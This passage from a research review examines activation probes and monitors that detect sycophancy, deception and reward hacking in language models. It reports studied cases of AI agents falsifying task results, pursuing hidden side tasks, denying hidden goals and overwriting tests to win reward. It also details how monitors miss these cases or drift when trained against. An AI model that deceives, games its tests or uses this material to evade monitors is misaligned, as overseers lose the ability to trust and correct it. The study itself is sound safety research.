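Poor labels can also create a signal. Villuri and colleagues first labelled the written conclusions by keyword overlap, which marked 15.7% of them as correct. Under stricter judging, the share fell to 5.5%, and different predictors performed best. A keyword label depends partly on wording, so a probe that detects wording can predict the label without detecting correctness.

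Another control removes the evidence that the probe is supposed to need. In the yes-or-no version of the logic task, it is impossible to tell whether a conclusion follows without seeing the premises. Yet when Villuri and colleagues deleted the premises, a probe's AUROC only fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of its signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. The probe depended much more on the premises when the false conclusions used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped. Deleting the premises then lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592. The equivalent test for sycophancy is to delete the user's claim or objection. If the probe still flags the reply, it is probably responding to the reply's wording.

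Beating a text-only baseline is weaker evidence when the baseline is crude. A word counter cannot distinguish "the user is right and I was wrong" from "I was right and the user is wrong", so a probe might beat it just because the model's hidden states encode the sentence's meaning. A language-model judge or a trained text classifier is a harder test. Losing to a word counter, as Duszenko and colleagues' probe did on Falcon-H1R, is a clearer result than beating one.

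### Honest replies that look deceptive

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had built for Llama-3.3-70B. One was trained on facts that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the other on role-played characters with a reason to lie. The test replies often contained falsehoods but misled nobody, as when the model played a game of "wrong answers only" or an actor rehearsed a line in which a student gives a teacher a false excuse. Every reply was labelled honest, so any flag counted as a false positive.

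Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of replies in the tests of sarcasm, the wrong-answers game, counterfactual statements and the recital. Their false-positive rates were below 36% when the model played an alien or had to paraphrase or translate someone else's lie. When it played a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of replies and the other probe flagged 4%.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play framing, false content or the topic of deception, and do not detect an intent to deceive. The tests do not establish which of these the probes respond to. A recital and a translation can repeat the same kind of lie, but only the recital consistently triggered both probes. The paraphrases may have scored lower because the model surrounded the lie with ordinary explanation and the score was averaged over all tokens. The alien test may have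 been easier because some of its replies were true. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues also acknowledge that their findings apply only to these two probes.

Similar tests would be easy to build for the three failures. A sycophancy probe should give a low score when the model agrees with a user who is right, apologises but keeps its answer, or translates a flattering letter. A correctness probe should not give a high score to a wrong answer just because it sounds confident. A reward-hacking probe should give low scores to a discussion of known exploits and to an edit to a test that really was faulty.

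### Lie detectors that follow instructions

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used the opposite labels for role-play. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it suits the character. A medieval physician's false claim is therefore a lie in their data, whereas a medieval peasant's was honest in the other test. The same flag would be a hit in one study and a false alarm in the other. Before choosing a test, a developer has to decide whether the monitor should catch falsehoods or attempts to mislead.

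Von Klinski and colleagues' dataset contains 8,916 replies from three models, which answered questions both as assistants and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. At first, all the true replies came with the assistant prompt and all the false ones with a character prompt, so a probe could tell them apart by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers placed both replies after the same character prompt.

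They also built tests in which truth conflicts with another property. In one, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 and requires the answer in square brackets. The true reply, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the false reply, "[11]", follows it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate false replies as more truthful than true ones.

| Training data for the probe | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Formatting test |
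|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

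The first two probes seemed to work until both replies had the same prompt. The next three did better, but on the formatting test they still tended to score the reply that followed the instruction higher. Inserting prewritten replies probably didn't cause the drop, since the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when both replies followed the ordinary assistant prompt.

The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' redesigned probe. Its training data include questions for which the prompt demands the wrong answer. For example, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No" and asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data contain both "Yes" and "No" as replies, labelled by whether they are true, so the probe cannot succeed by detecting whether a reply follows the instruction. It cannot rely on likelihood either, because the model assigns the false reply more than 99% of the two replies' combined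 probability. A version trained without the extra topic of chemical symbols did equally well, which suggests that the improvement came from the questions that demand a wrong answer.

The redesigned probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, since its training data separated truth from obedience. The result on the characters is better evidence, but on Gemma 3 27B the probe's average AUROC was 0.900 with the shared prompt and only 0.693 when the model played a wizard from *Harry Potter*. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests that set truth against another property, but only 0.171 with the shared character prompt. Some further confounder must be affecting the scores. The study reports only AUROCs, which don't show how many false alarms the redesigned probe would raise at a working threshold.

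Obedience is an especially worrying confounder for sycophancy because a user who insists on a wrong answer is implicitly asking the model to agree. A truth probe that actually detects compliance could rate the sycophantic reply as more truthful than the candid one. A reward hack can also look obedient if the model was told to make the tests pass.

### Labels that agree on every training example

The formatting test works because it separates two labels that usually agree. If they agree on every training example, nothing in the training data shows which one the probe has learned:

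| Question | True answer | What the model says |
|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | Yes |
| Is Rome in Spain? | No | No |
| Is 7 a prime number? | Yes | Yes |
| Is 9 a prime number? | No | No |

Fitting a probe to the second column gives the same weights as fitting it to the third, and adding more rows like these would not change that. The four rows therefore can't show whether the probe tracks the truth or the model's answer. Suppose a user insists that 9 is prime and the model gives in. A probe that tracks the truth should then output "No", while one that tracks the model's answer should output "Yes".

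Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this problem with a simple game. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same. With rivals they always differ, so the scores of a single probe for the two labels must add up to 1:

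AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma-2-9B model for playing this way until it lied on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted only on ally trials had an AUROC on rival trials of 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the required answer. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials recovered the truth from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so they still contained the true value. This second probe had about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of separating the labels.

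It is less clear whether the model used that value. The prompt states the value, so the probe may have detected a stored copy of the prompt. When Jayabahu added the second probe's direction to the rewarded model's activations, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

Refitting a probe can make the ambiguity look like a change in the model. Jayabahu tried 14 versions of the system prompt on Llama-3.1-8B without changing its weights. Probes refitted on each version's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single frozen probe ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. On one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, so validating them on more ally trials would not have revealed the difference.

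Correctness probes have a similar problem when a model usually endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones, because a probe can then track the model's judgement instead of correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) looked at cases where the model's judgement was mistaken and found that directions fitted to correctness could score wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected.

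For reward hacking, the label can coincide with the model version, as in Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor, or with whether the hack succeeded. Jiang and colleagues tested whether their monitors trained on successful hacks missed attempts only because they had a different number of positive examples from monitors trained on attempts. After they matched these numbers, two monitors trained on successful hacks still had AUROCs of only 0.44 and 0.18 for attempts, compared with 0.94 to 0.99 for monitors trained on attempts. Detectors given only the text or code had the same failure, so comparing against a text-only baseline would not have exposed the problem. Only test cases where the attempt and success labels disagree could expose it.

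### Changed text or a changed model

After further training, a probe's score on a model's replies can change for two reasons. The model may write different text, or it may process the same text differently. Running identical text through both models separates the two. If s(M, T) is the score when model M processes text T, then:

total change = [s(old, new text) − s(old, old text)] + [s(new, new text) − s(old, new text)]

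The first bracket holds the model fixed and changes the text. The second holds the text fixed and changes the model.

A 2026 student project at Stanford applied this test to sycophancy. The student used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on science questions in which the user states a wrong answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty of up to 1 for deferring to the user's belief, which a language-model judge scored. For the internal measure, the student projected the reply's activations onto the difference between the mean activations under prompts that encouraged flattery and under prompts that encouraged honesty.

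On 200 held-out questions, the judge's score fell by 4.4 points out of 100 in one training run and 7.5 in another, while the projection rose by 0.29 and 0.22. In the first run, almost the whole rise came from the new text. When the original model processed the trained model's replies, the projection was 0.32 higher than on its own replies. Switching to the trained model on the same replies changed the projection by −0.03, which is within the noise. The rise in that run is therefore not good evidence that the model had learned to hide its sycophancy.

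Accuracy also rose, by five and eight percentage points, so the model accepted the user's wrong answer less often. The new wording may have resembled the text used to build the direction without being more sycophantic, or the judge may have missed deference that the projection picked up. Either way, the higher projection is not evidence of a hidden sycophantic process behind a candid answer.

This course project tested one model on one task, and the projection rose by only about a tenth of its usual spread across questions. The report is inconsistent about whether the direction came from the average over the reply or from its last token. The rise appeared in both training runs and at all five layers tested, but the report separates the effect of the text from the effect of the model for only one of the two runs with the penalty. The project demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence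 about how sycophancy training usually changes a model.

The same test could help with Wilhelm and colleagues' reward-hacking monitor. If a benign answer scored highly whenever the hacking adapter processed it, the monitor would be detecting the adapter. For a correctness probe, the test would show whether the score changed after fine-tuning because the model reasoned differently or because it processed the same reasoning differently.

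### When the model believes what it states

Some deception probes depend on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that such a probe won't flag a false statement that the model believes. In a toy experiment, two models were hostile to users on the same topic at similar rates, but a probe for deceptive intent flagged one 96% of the time and the other 21%.

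Haralambiev's explanation is that the second model treated its hostility as helpful and so had no conflict to detect. The experiment shows that a probe can miss harmful behaviour, but it is weaker evidence for that explanation. In the same layers, the probe flagged the unmodified model 33% of the time, although that model was never hostile. A second probe separated the two hostile models completely, but its output depended on the exact wording of the text, which would be hard to explain if it were detecting a settled belief. The paper also proves that some harmful behaviour would be infeasible to detect, but the proof assumes a trigger as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. The experiment does not show that training produces such a trigger.

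A probe can sometimes still detect the truth when a model adopts a different view. Von Klinski and colleagues' redesigned probe separated true from false statements even when Llama played characters who rejected the facts. But role-play in a prompt may leave the model's ordinary knowledge in place, while further training could change it.

None of these experiments tests whether the argument applies to sycophancy, so what follows is an inference. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees. If the model still represents Canberra as the answer, a probe for conflict could detect the mismatch. If the conversation or earlier training has changed the answer the model represents, there is no conflict and the probe may not flag the reply. A probe trained to recognise retractions still could, because it does not depend on such a conflict. Sycophantic praise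 is even harder to detect, since there may be no settled fact for the model to contradict.

Xi and colleagues measured a similar problem with miscalibration, where their probe gave high scores to Qwen's consistent mistakes. For reward hacking, a probe for deliberate cheating could miss a shortcut that the model treats as a legitimate solution. Developers can check for this weakness by asking the same question in a fresh conversation without pressure. If the model gives the same wrong answer, they should count that case separately, because a low score from a conflict probe provides little information about it.

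### A checklist of controls

- Shuffle the training labels, within topics or tasks where possible. Accuracy should fall to chance.
- Train a strong text-only baseline on everything the model has processed up to the probed token. The probe should beat it on new data.
- Delete the evidence the probe should need, such as the user's claim. Its advantage should largely disappear.
- Test harmless look-alikes at the working threshold and report the false-positive rate for each kind.
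- Include cases where the intended label disagrees with truth, compliance, likelihood or model version, as appropriate.
- Run identical text through the old and new models with the same frozen probe.
- Report misses separately for errors that the model also makes without pressure.

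## How probes hold up on new models, on new tasks and at low false-alarm rates

Developers replace their models often, and a probe fitted on one version may not work on the activations of the next. Refitting it for every release means collecting labelled examples and extracting activations again, so a probe that kept working without refitting would save a lot of effort. Most direct tests of whether probes keep working this way use probes for harmful requests. They show how a probe can fail on a new model, but not how often probes for sycophancy, correctness or reward hacking would fail.

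### Probes carried over to successor models

Tsatsos trained probes on four Qwen and Llama base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied each one unchanged to two successors, the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The training prompts came from XSTest, which uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. On types of prompt excluded from training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models. The AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors.

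The activations had changed much more than one would guess from these figures. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° between each base model and its successors. The probes kept working because a linear probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along its weights. Suppose the two class averages in the successor are 10 units apart, in a direction 30° away from the probe's. Along the probe's direction, they are still 10 × cos 30° ≈ 8.7 units apart. If both classes have the same spread, equal in every direction, the probe keeps 87% of the available separation, and an AUROC of 0.93 falls only to 0.90.

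On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Real activations are not spread equally in all directions, and some of the rotation may have been in directions that the probe ignores. On the instruction-tuned models, the share kept was above the prediction in some families and below it in others. The angle was therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still worked. In the distilled models, directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

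Tsatsos also tried checkpoints trained only with reinforcement learning, but their activations were nearly identical to those of the base models (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998), so the results could not show whether a probe still works after a model changes.

Other training runs changed the activations more. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, a probe for information given earlier in the prompt was fitted on the base model and frozen, and its score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during GRPO on a coding reward. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint limited the fall to 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a steeper decline. Probes matched to a model still in training were near chance within 1,500 further steps. Training a model against a probe can cause further drift.

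Moving a probe to a model that is not a successor is harder still. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries this by describing activations relative to a shared set of anchors. On BeaverTails, a safety dataset, a probe had 82.0% recall at a 10% false-positive rate on the model it was trained on. A probe transferred from another model had 55.4% recall, or 63.5% after calibration. The loss looked smaller when measured by AUROC.

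### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

AUROC can miss such losses because it depends only on the order of the scores. Take the earlier invented example of three sycophantic and four candid answers, with a threshold of 6.5, and suppose an update adds the same vector c to every activation. A linear score w·h + b then changes by w·c for every answer, which leaves the order as it was:

| Change in every score | Sycophantic | Candid | AUROC | Caught at 6.5 | Wrongly flagged at 6.5 |
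|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 7, 4 | 6, 3, 2, 1 | 0.92 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| −3 | 6, 4, 1 | 3, 0, −1, −2 | 0.92 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| +4 | 13, 11, 8 | 10, 7, 6, 5 | 0.92 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

After the downward shift, the monitor never raises an alarm. A developer wouldn't notice the problem from the AUROC alone, and might think the model had become less sycophantic if they tracked only the number of alarms.

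Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the same effect in real models. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and kept both fixed when they replaced the model with an updated version. In 18 tests on 16 public updates, the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in another.

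The largest increase came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, which raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12% and the share of harmful prompts detected from 40% to 79%. Moving from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of the instruction-tuned model lowered detection from 73.8% to 36.5%, although the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

A constant shift in benign scores explained only some of the changes in false-positive rate. Shire and Kim looked at 120 combinations of update and layer in which the rate had moved substantially. The change in the average benign score accounted for the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 32 of them. The changes in average and spread together did so in 103.

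The training data also mattered. After the Mistral base model was fine-tuned for 25 steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, it was 21 times the target. Training aimed at the property a probe measures may therefore disturb the probe's threshold most. If this also holds for sycophancy, a sycophancy probe's threshold would be least reliable just after developers had trained the model to be less sycophantic.

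A developer can easily correct the false-positive rate of a probe that reads prompts by running stored benign prompts through the new model and moving the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them again. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim report doing this, resetting the threshold brought the false-positive rate to within about 2% of its target. It does not restore lost detection, however. On the Mistral update with the largest increase in false positives, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

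A probe for sycophancy or reward hacking is usually applied to the model's own replies, which also change when the model is updated. Running the new model on stored replies would show how it processes old text, but setting the probe's threshold properly would require replies from the new model that someone has checked are candid.

A threshold can also fail on new text when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another prompt set. The probes' default threshold also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sounded harmful but were benign, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

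Ordinary users' messages can also raise a probe's false-alarm rate. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of benign instructions. At one such threshold, a linear probe on Llama-2 flagged 19.8% of prompts from real users. They also found that a detector could rank some kinds of attack well above benign prompts on average but rarely catch them at its threshold. A sycophancy probe could likewise rank cases well but miss most of them at its threshold. In Llama, the factual and opinion probes did not even rank each other's cases well.

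### False alarms per turn and per trajectory

Agents complicate monitoring further because a monitor can raise an alarm at any point in a long task. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase or tidying a mailbox, and added pressure through events such as a notice from an authority or a corrupted file. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user it was unreadable. Another wrote its own label file, emailed it, reported success and got the higher task-completion score. Using that score as a training reward would favour the deception.

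A language-model judge compared each agent's reports with the record of its actions. Zhang and colleagues then ran the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained logistic-regression probes on its hidden states. Each trajectory (one complete agent run) received the score of its highest-scoring token. The test trajectories came from Gemini agents, so the probes show how GLM represented the transcripts, not what Gemini represented when it wrote them.

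The falsification probe, which targets explicit claims that the record contradicts, had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 positive and 295 negative trajectories. A combined detector that also covered omissions and evasive wording had an AUROC of 0.943. The table shows the share of deceptive trajectories that each caught.

| False-positive rate on neutral turns | Falsification | Any deception |
|---|---|---|
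| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

For falsification, these percentages correspond to 7, 21 and 37 trajectories out of 37. Most of the deceptive trajectories must score in the narrow range between the 1% and 5% thresholds, so a small shift in scores could greatly change how many are detected. With only 37 cases, the percentages are also imprecise.

The rates in the table's first column apply to single turns, while the detection rates apply to whole trajectories. A trajectory in this benchmark averages about 16 turns, and one false alarm is enough to flag it. If a monitor has a false-positive rate of f on each turn and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags an honest trajectory of n turns is:

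1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The share of honest trajectories a monitor flags depends on how its false alarms are spread across trajectories, as well as on the per-turn false-alarm rate. With a per-turn rate of 2% and 16 turns per trajectory, the share is 28% if false alarms are independent across turns, but it can be as low as 2% if they all fall in the same few trajectories.

The AUROC of 0.979 suggests that the false alarms in this test were far from independent. At the 2% threshold, the probe missed 43% of the falsifying trajectories, and any negative trajectory it flagged must have scored higher than every one it missed. If it had flagged 28% of the negatives, at least 0.43 × 0.28 = 12% of positive-negative pairs would have been in the wrong order. Assuming the AUROC compares whole trajectories, as the counts suggest, only 2.1% were, so the probe flagged at most about 5% of the negative trajectories.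 This limit comes from one small test and may not hold for longer tasks or another agent.

### How many alarms are right

Even with the correct unit, the usefulness of an alarm depends on how common the failure is. Let π be the share of trajectories that are deceptive, r the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of honest trajectories that it flags. The share of alarms that are right is:

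precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Take a hypothetical monitor with r = 60% and f = 2%, both measured on whole trajectories, and let it check 10,000 of them.

| Deceptive trajectories | Right alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 180 | 77% |
| 1% | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 200 | 3% |

The monitor and its AUROC are the same in every row. If the 2% false-positive rate were per turn, with independent errors over 16 turns, the middle row would have 2,772 false alarms, and only 2% of the alarms would be correct. Combining a per-turn false-positive rate with a per-trajectory detection rate in one formula can therefore make a monitor look about ten times as precise as it is.

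A monitor with low precision can still be useful. In the middle row, a reviewer who read the 258 flagged trajectories would find 60 of the 100 deceptive ones while reading under 3% of the total. But blocking every flagged trajectory would stop more than three honest ones for each deceptive one.

The value of π is hard to know in advance. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the judge found deception in none of Claude Opus 5's trajectories that it could classify and in 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The benchmark deliberately puts agents under pressure, so the rate could be much lower in ordinary use.

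### Falsehood probes that beat text monitors

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, obtained much better results at a strict threshold by training more expressive probes on far more data. They aimed to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Because a model's beliefs are hard to establish, their training examples are mostly statements that contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation.

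The dataset contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including deception games, lies told under pressure, disreputable personas, false reports of tool results and very long conversations. About three quarters come from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no reply. Both the original answer and the reply about it could be honest or deceptive, so neither a false first answer nor the word "Yes" was enough to determine the label. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages.

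The evidence suggests that the number of training examples contributed more to the results than the variety of families did. The probes kept improving as examples were added, up to the full training set of about 153,000. At a fixed number of examples, adding families helped mainly when the training set was small and would otherwise have used only one family. With 39,000 examples, going from 14 families to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

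The main test used SHADE-Arena, where agents carry out ordinary tasks with tools. In half the episodes, the system prompt also assigned a hidden side task, such as sending money to a particular account. After each step, the researchers appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer, once as "No." and once as "Yes." Each step's score was the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. The first action towards the side task and every step after it counted as positive.

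The comparison covered four kinds of probe. The simplest averaged separate linear probes from several layers. The early-fusion covariance (EFC) probe used the average activations over the final turns and how those activations varied together. The axial probe was a small transformer that read across tokens and layers. The table gives the share of positive steps flagged at a 1% false-positive rate per step.

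| Agent | EFC probe | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 70.6% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano, 30B | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Super, 120B | 32.9% | 38.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra, 550B | 29.1% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3, 2.8T | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The probes did poorly on the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models, but size was not the only factor. Detection levelled off in Qwen from 27 billion parameters, and it was much lower in the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron model than in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best kind of probe also varied between models. The linear ensemble did best on Nemotron-3 Ultra but caught only 16.4% of the positive steps on Kimi K3. The last column therefore assumes a choice of probe that a developer could make only with labelled test data.

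On Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe caught 73.0% of the positive steps, while Qwen caught 30.2% when it monitored its own transcripts. A Kimi K3 monitor trailed the probe by 25 to 28 percentage points across the SHADE-Arena and BashArena environments. On Kimi K3's own SHADE-Arena episodes, a GPT-6.1 Sol monitor did slightly better than the probe, at 65.1% against 64.5%.

Some text monitors had no usable threshold at a 1% false-alarm rate. The Claude monitors refused to review too many harmless steps, and the researchers counted each refusal as an alarm. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its maximum score to too many harmless steps from two of the agents. The probes' lead over these monitors therefore comes partly from refusals and coarse scoring.

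The text monitors also were not given the system prompt that assigned the side task, whereas the agent's activations could carry information from it. But the probes did more than detect that prompt. Steps under the prompt but before the side task began counted as negatives and made up 35% of all negatives for Qwen3.5-397B, so a probe that flagged every step under the prompt would have had a false-positive rate of at least 35%.

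The 1% false-alarm rate in these results is per step, and the researchers obtained it by setting each threshold on the test data. An honest SHADE-Arena episode with Qwen3.5-397B lasts about 31 steps, so a monitor would falsely flag about 27% of such episodes if its errors were independent. Detection per episode could also be higher than the table suggests, because the monitor has many chances to catch a side task. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

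They tested a closer match to a naturally hidden goal using eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B. Each had learned to pursue a goal that its prompt did not mention and to deny having it. With a new axial probe for each version, the median AUROC for separating false denials from honest ones was 0.91. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probes caught a median of only 40% of false denials, with a range of 5% to 94%. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and using its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" worked about as well, with medians of 0.91 and 39%.

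The 5% came from a model trained to do badly at mathematics in English. When the conversation contained an example of this behaviour, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example the model may not have believed it had the goal of doing badly. If so, it was not knowingly saying anything false for the probe to detect, which is the weakness Haralambiev described.

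The test most similar to sycophancy also shows how well a threshold set on one dataset works on a new task. The model consistently gave one answer to a multiple-choice question, then switched when a hint pointed to another. The researchers asked whether it would have given the new answer without the hint, and the probe had to detect a false "Yes". They set the probe's threshold to flag 5% of honest examples from the original dataset. On every model except Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the false replies and flagged at most 7% of the honest ones. On those two models, the axial and EFC probes flagged 20% to 97% of the honest replies.

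## Using probes to shape training, and what that does to their readings

A probe can lose accuracy when a developer updates the model, even if the update had nothing to do with the probe. The risk is greater when the probe's score feeds into training, because training then favours any change that lowers the score, including changes that hide a fault from the probe without fixing it. Developers still have reasons to use the score in training, since a probe takes little compute to run on every training answer and may detect a fault that the reward misses.

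### Where the score enters training

Researchers have used probe scores in training in several ways:

- A penalty lowers the reward for flagged answers.
- A filter removes flagged answers from the training update.
- A reward based on the probe replaces or supplements an outside judge.
- A loss term acts on the model directly. Training calculates how each weight affects the probe's score and adjusts the weights to lower it.
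- Probe scores can label examples for later fine-tuning, as in Xi and colleagues' work on stated confidence.
- A correction uses a probe's direction to remove a bias from a reward model.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, credits Papadatos and Freedman with an early probe-based penalty against sycophancy in 2024. Others have since used probes in training to reduce toxicity, deception and hallucination.

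Penalties and filters affect the advantages in GRPO differently. Suppose a group contains one correct program, one hack and two failures, and a program gets a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The table shows the advantages when a monitor catches the hack.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage, no monitor | Advantage, penalty of 3 | Advantage, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
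| Hack | 3.5 | +1.0 | −0.6 | none |
| Failure | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Failure | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

The penalty makes the hack less likely in future. The filter only stops this example from making it more likely.

### Penalties and filters against test overwriting

Wong and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, without written reasoning, and ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

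| Environment | Intended task | Flaw in the reward | Resulting hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve programming problems | A program can replace the function that tests it | Test overwriting |
| Medical chat | Match a physician's answer, for a reward of 1.0 | A wrong answer earns 0.5 if it agrees with the patient | Sycophancy |
| Biography | Write a detailed and accurate paragraph | Detail counts double | Hallucination |

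A model trained against a monitor can learn to satisfy it without behaving any better. The coding experiments started with a probe trained on other datasets about deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance. On coding answers, it had an AUROC of 0.84, caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of other answers. When this probe was used as a penalty in training, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the model ended up slightly worse at coding than it began. A penalty based on a language-model judge also failed in most runs.

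To test how much a monitor's accuracy matters, the researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, which produces errors with no pattern for a model to learn. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved coding ability at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

Part of the explanation is the average reward for each strategy. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks and the penalty is 3, a hack's average reward is 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and is mistakenly penalized 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. With the real probe's figures, the averages are 1.97 for a hack and 1.26 for an honest attempt, so hacking would have received more reward even if the probe's errors had been random.

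The judge is a better test of whether patterned errors matter. Before training, it caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other answers. The simulated monitor with 70% accuracy caught about as many hacks but wrongly flagged 30% of other answers. It still performed at least as well during training. This supports Wong and colleagues' conclusion that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts its performance during training.

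Probes trained on the hack itself did much better. Wong and colleagues collected hacks from three unmonitored runs and fitted a probe that reached an AUROC of 0.983 on other coding answers. When they repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty, none ended in reward hacking. The probe also suppressed hacking with seven new seeds, but its score for the same text was on average 0.32 lower on the trained model's activations than on the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. This representation drift was absent in the three repeated runs. But repeating a run means first completing it without a monitor, which they consider too expensive for most large training runs.

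Penalties that made up a larger share of the total reward suppressed hacking better but tended to cause more drift. At the strongest setting, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers. Filtering with the probe caused no drift, but some runs still ended in reward hacking.

Even a filter with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if it successfully replaced the tests and its program was wrong. Answers that replaced the tests but contained correct programs stayed in the training data, so the model still earned rewards for replacing the tests. A filter may therefore need to remove more than the confirmed hacks.

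Reward hacking was also less common on easier problems. Without a monitor, every run on the standard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made almost no difference, so easier problems seem to prevent some hacking rather than just delay it.

### Sycophantic medical answers and invented biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced some of the hardest training examples with easier ones, used the probes as filters instead of penalties, and chose more capable judges. The table shows the percentage-point change in the hacking rate compared with unmonitored training.

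| Environment | Monitor | First version | After the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biography | Probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biography | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

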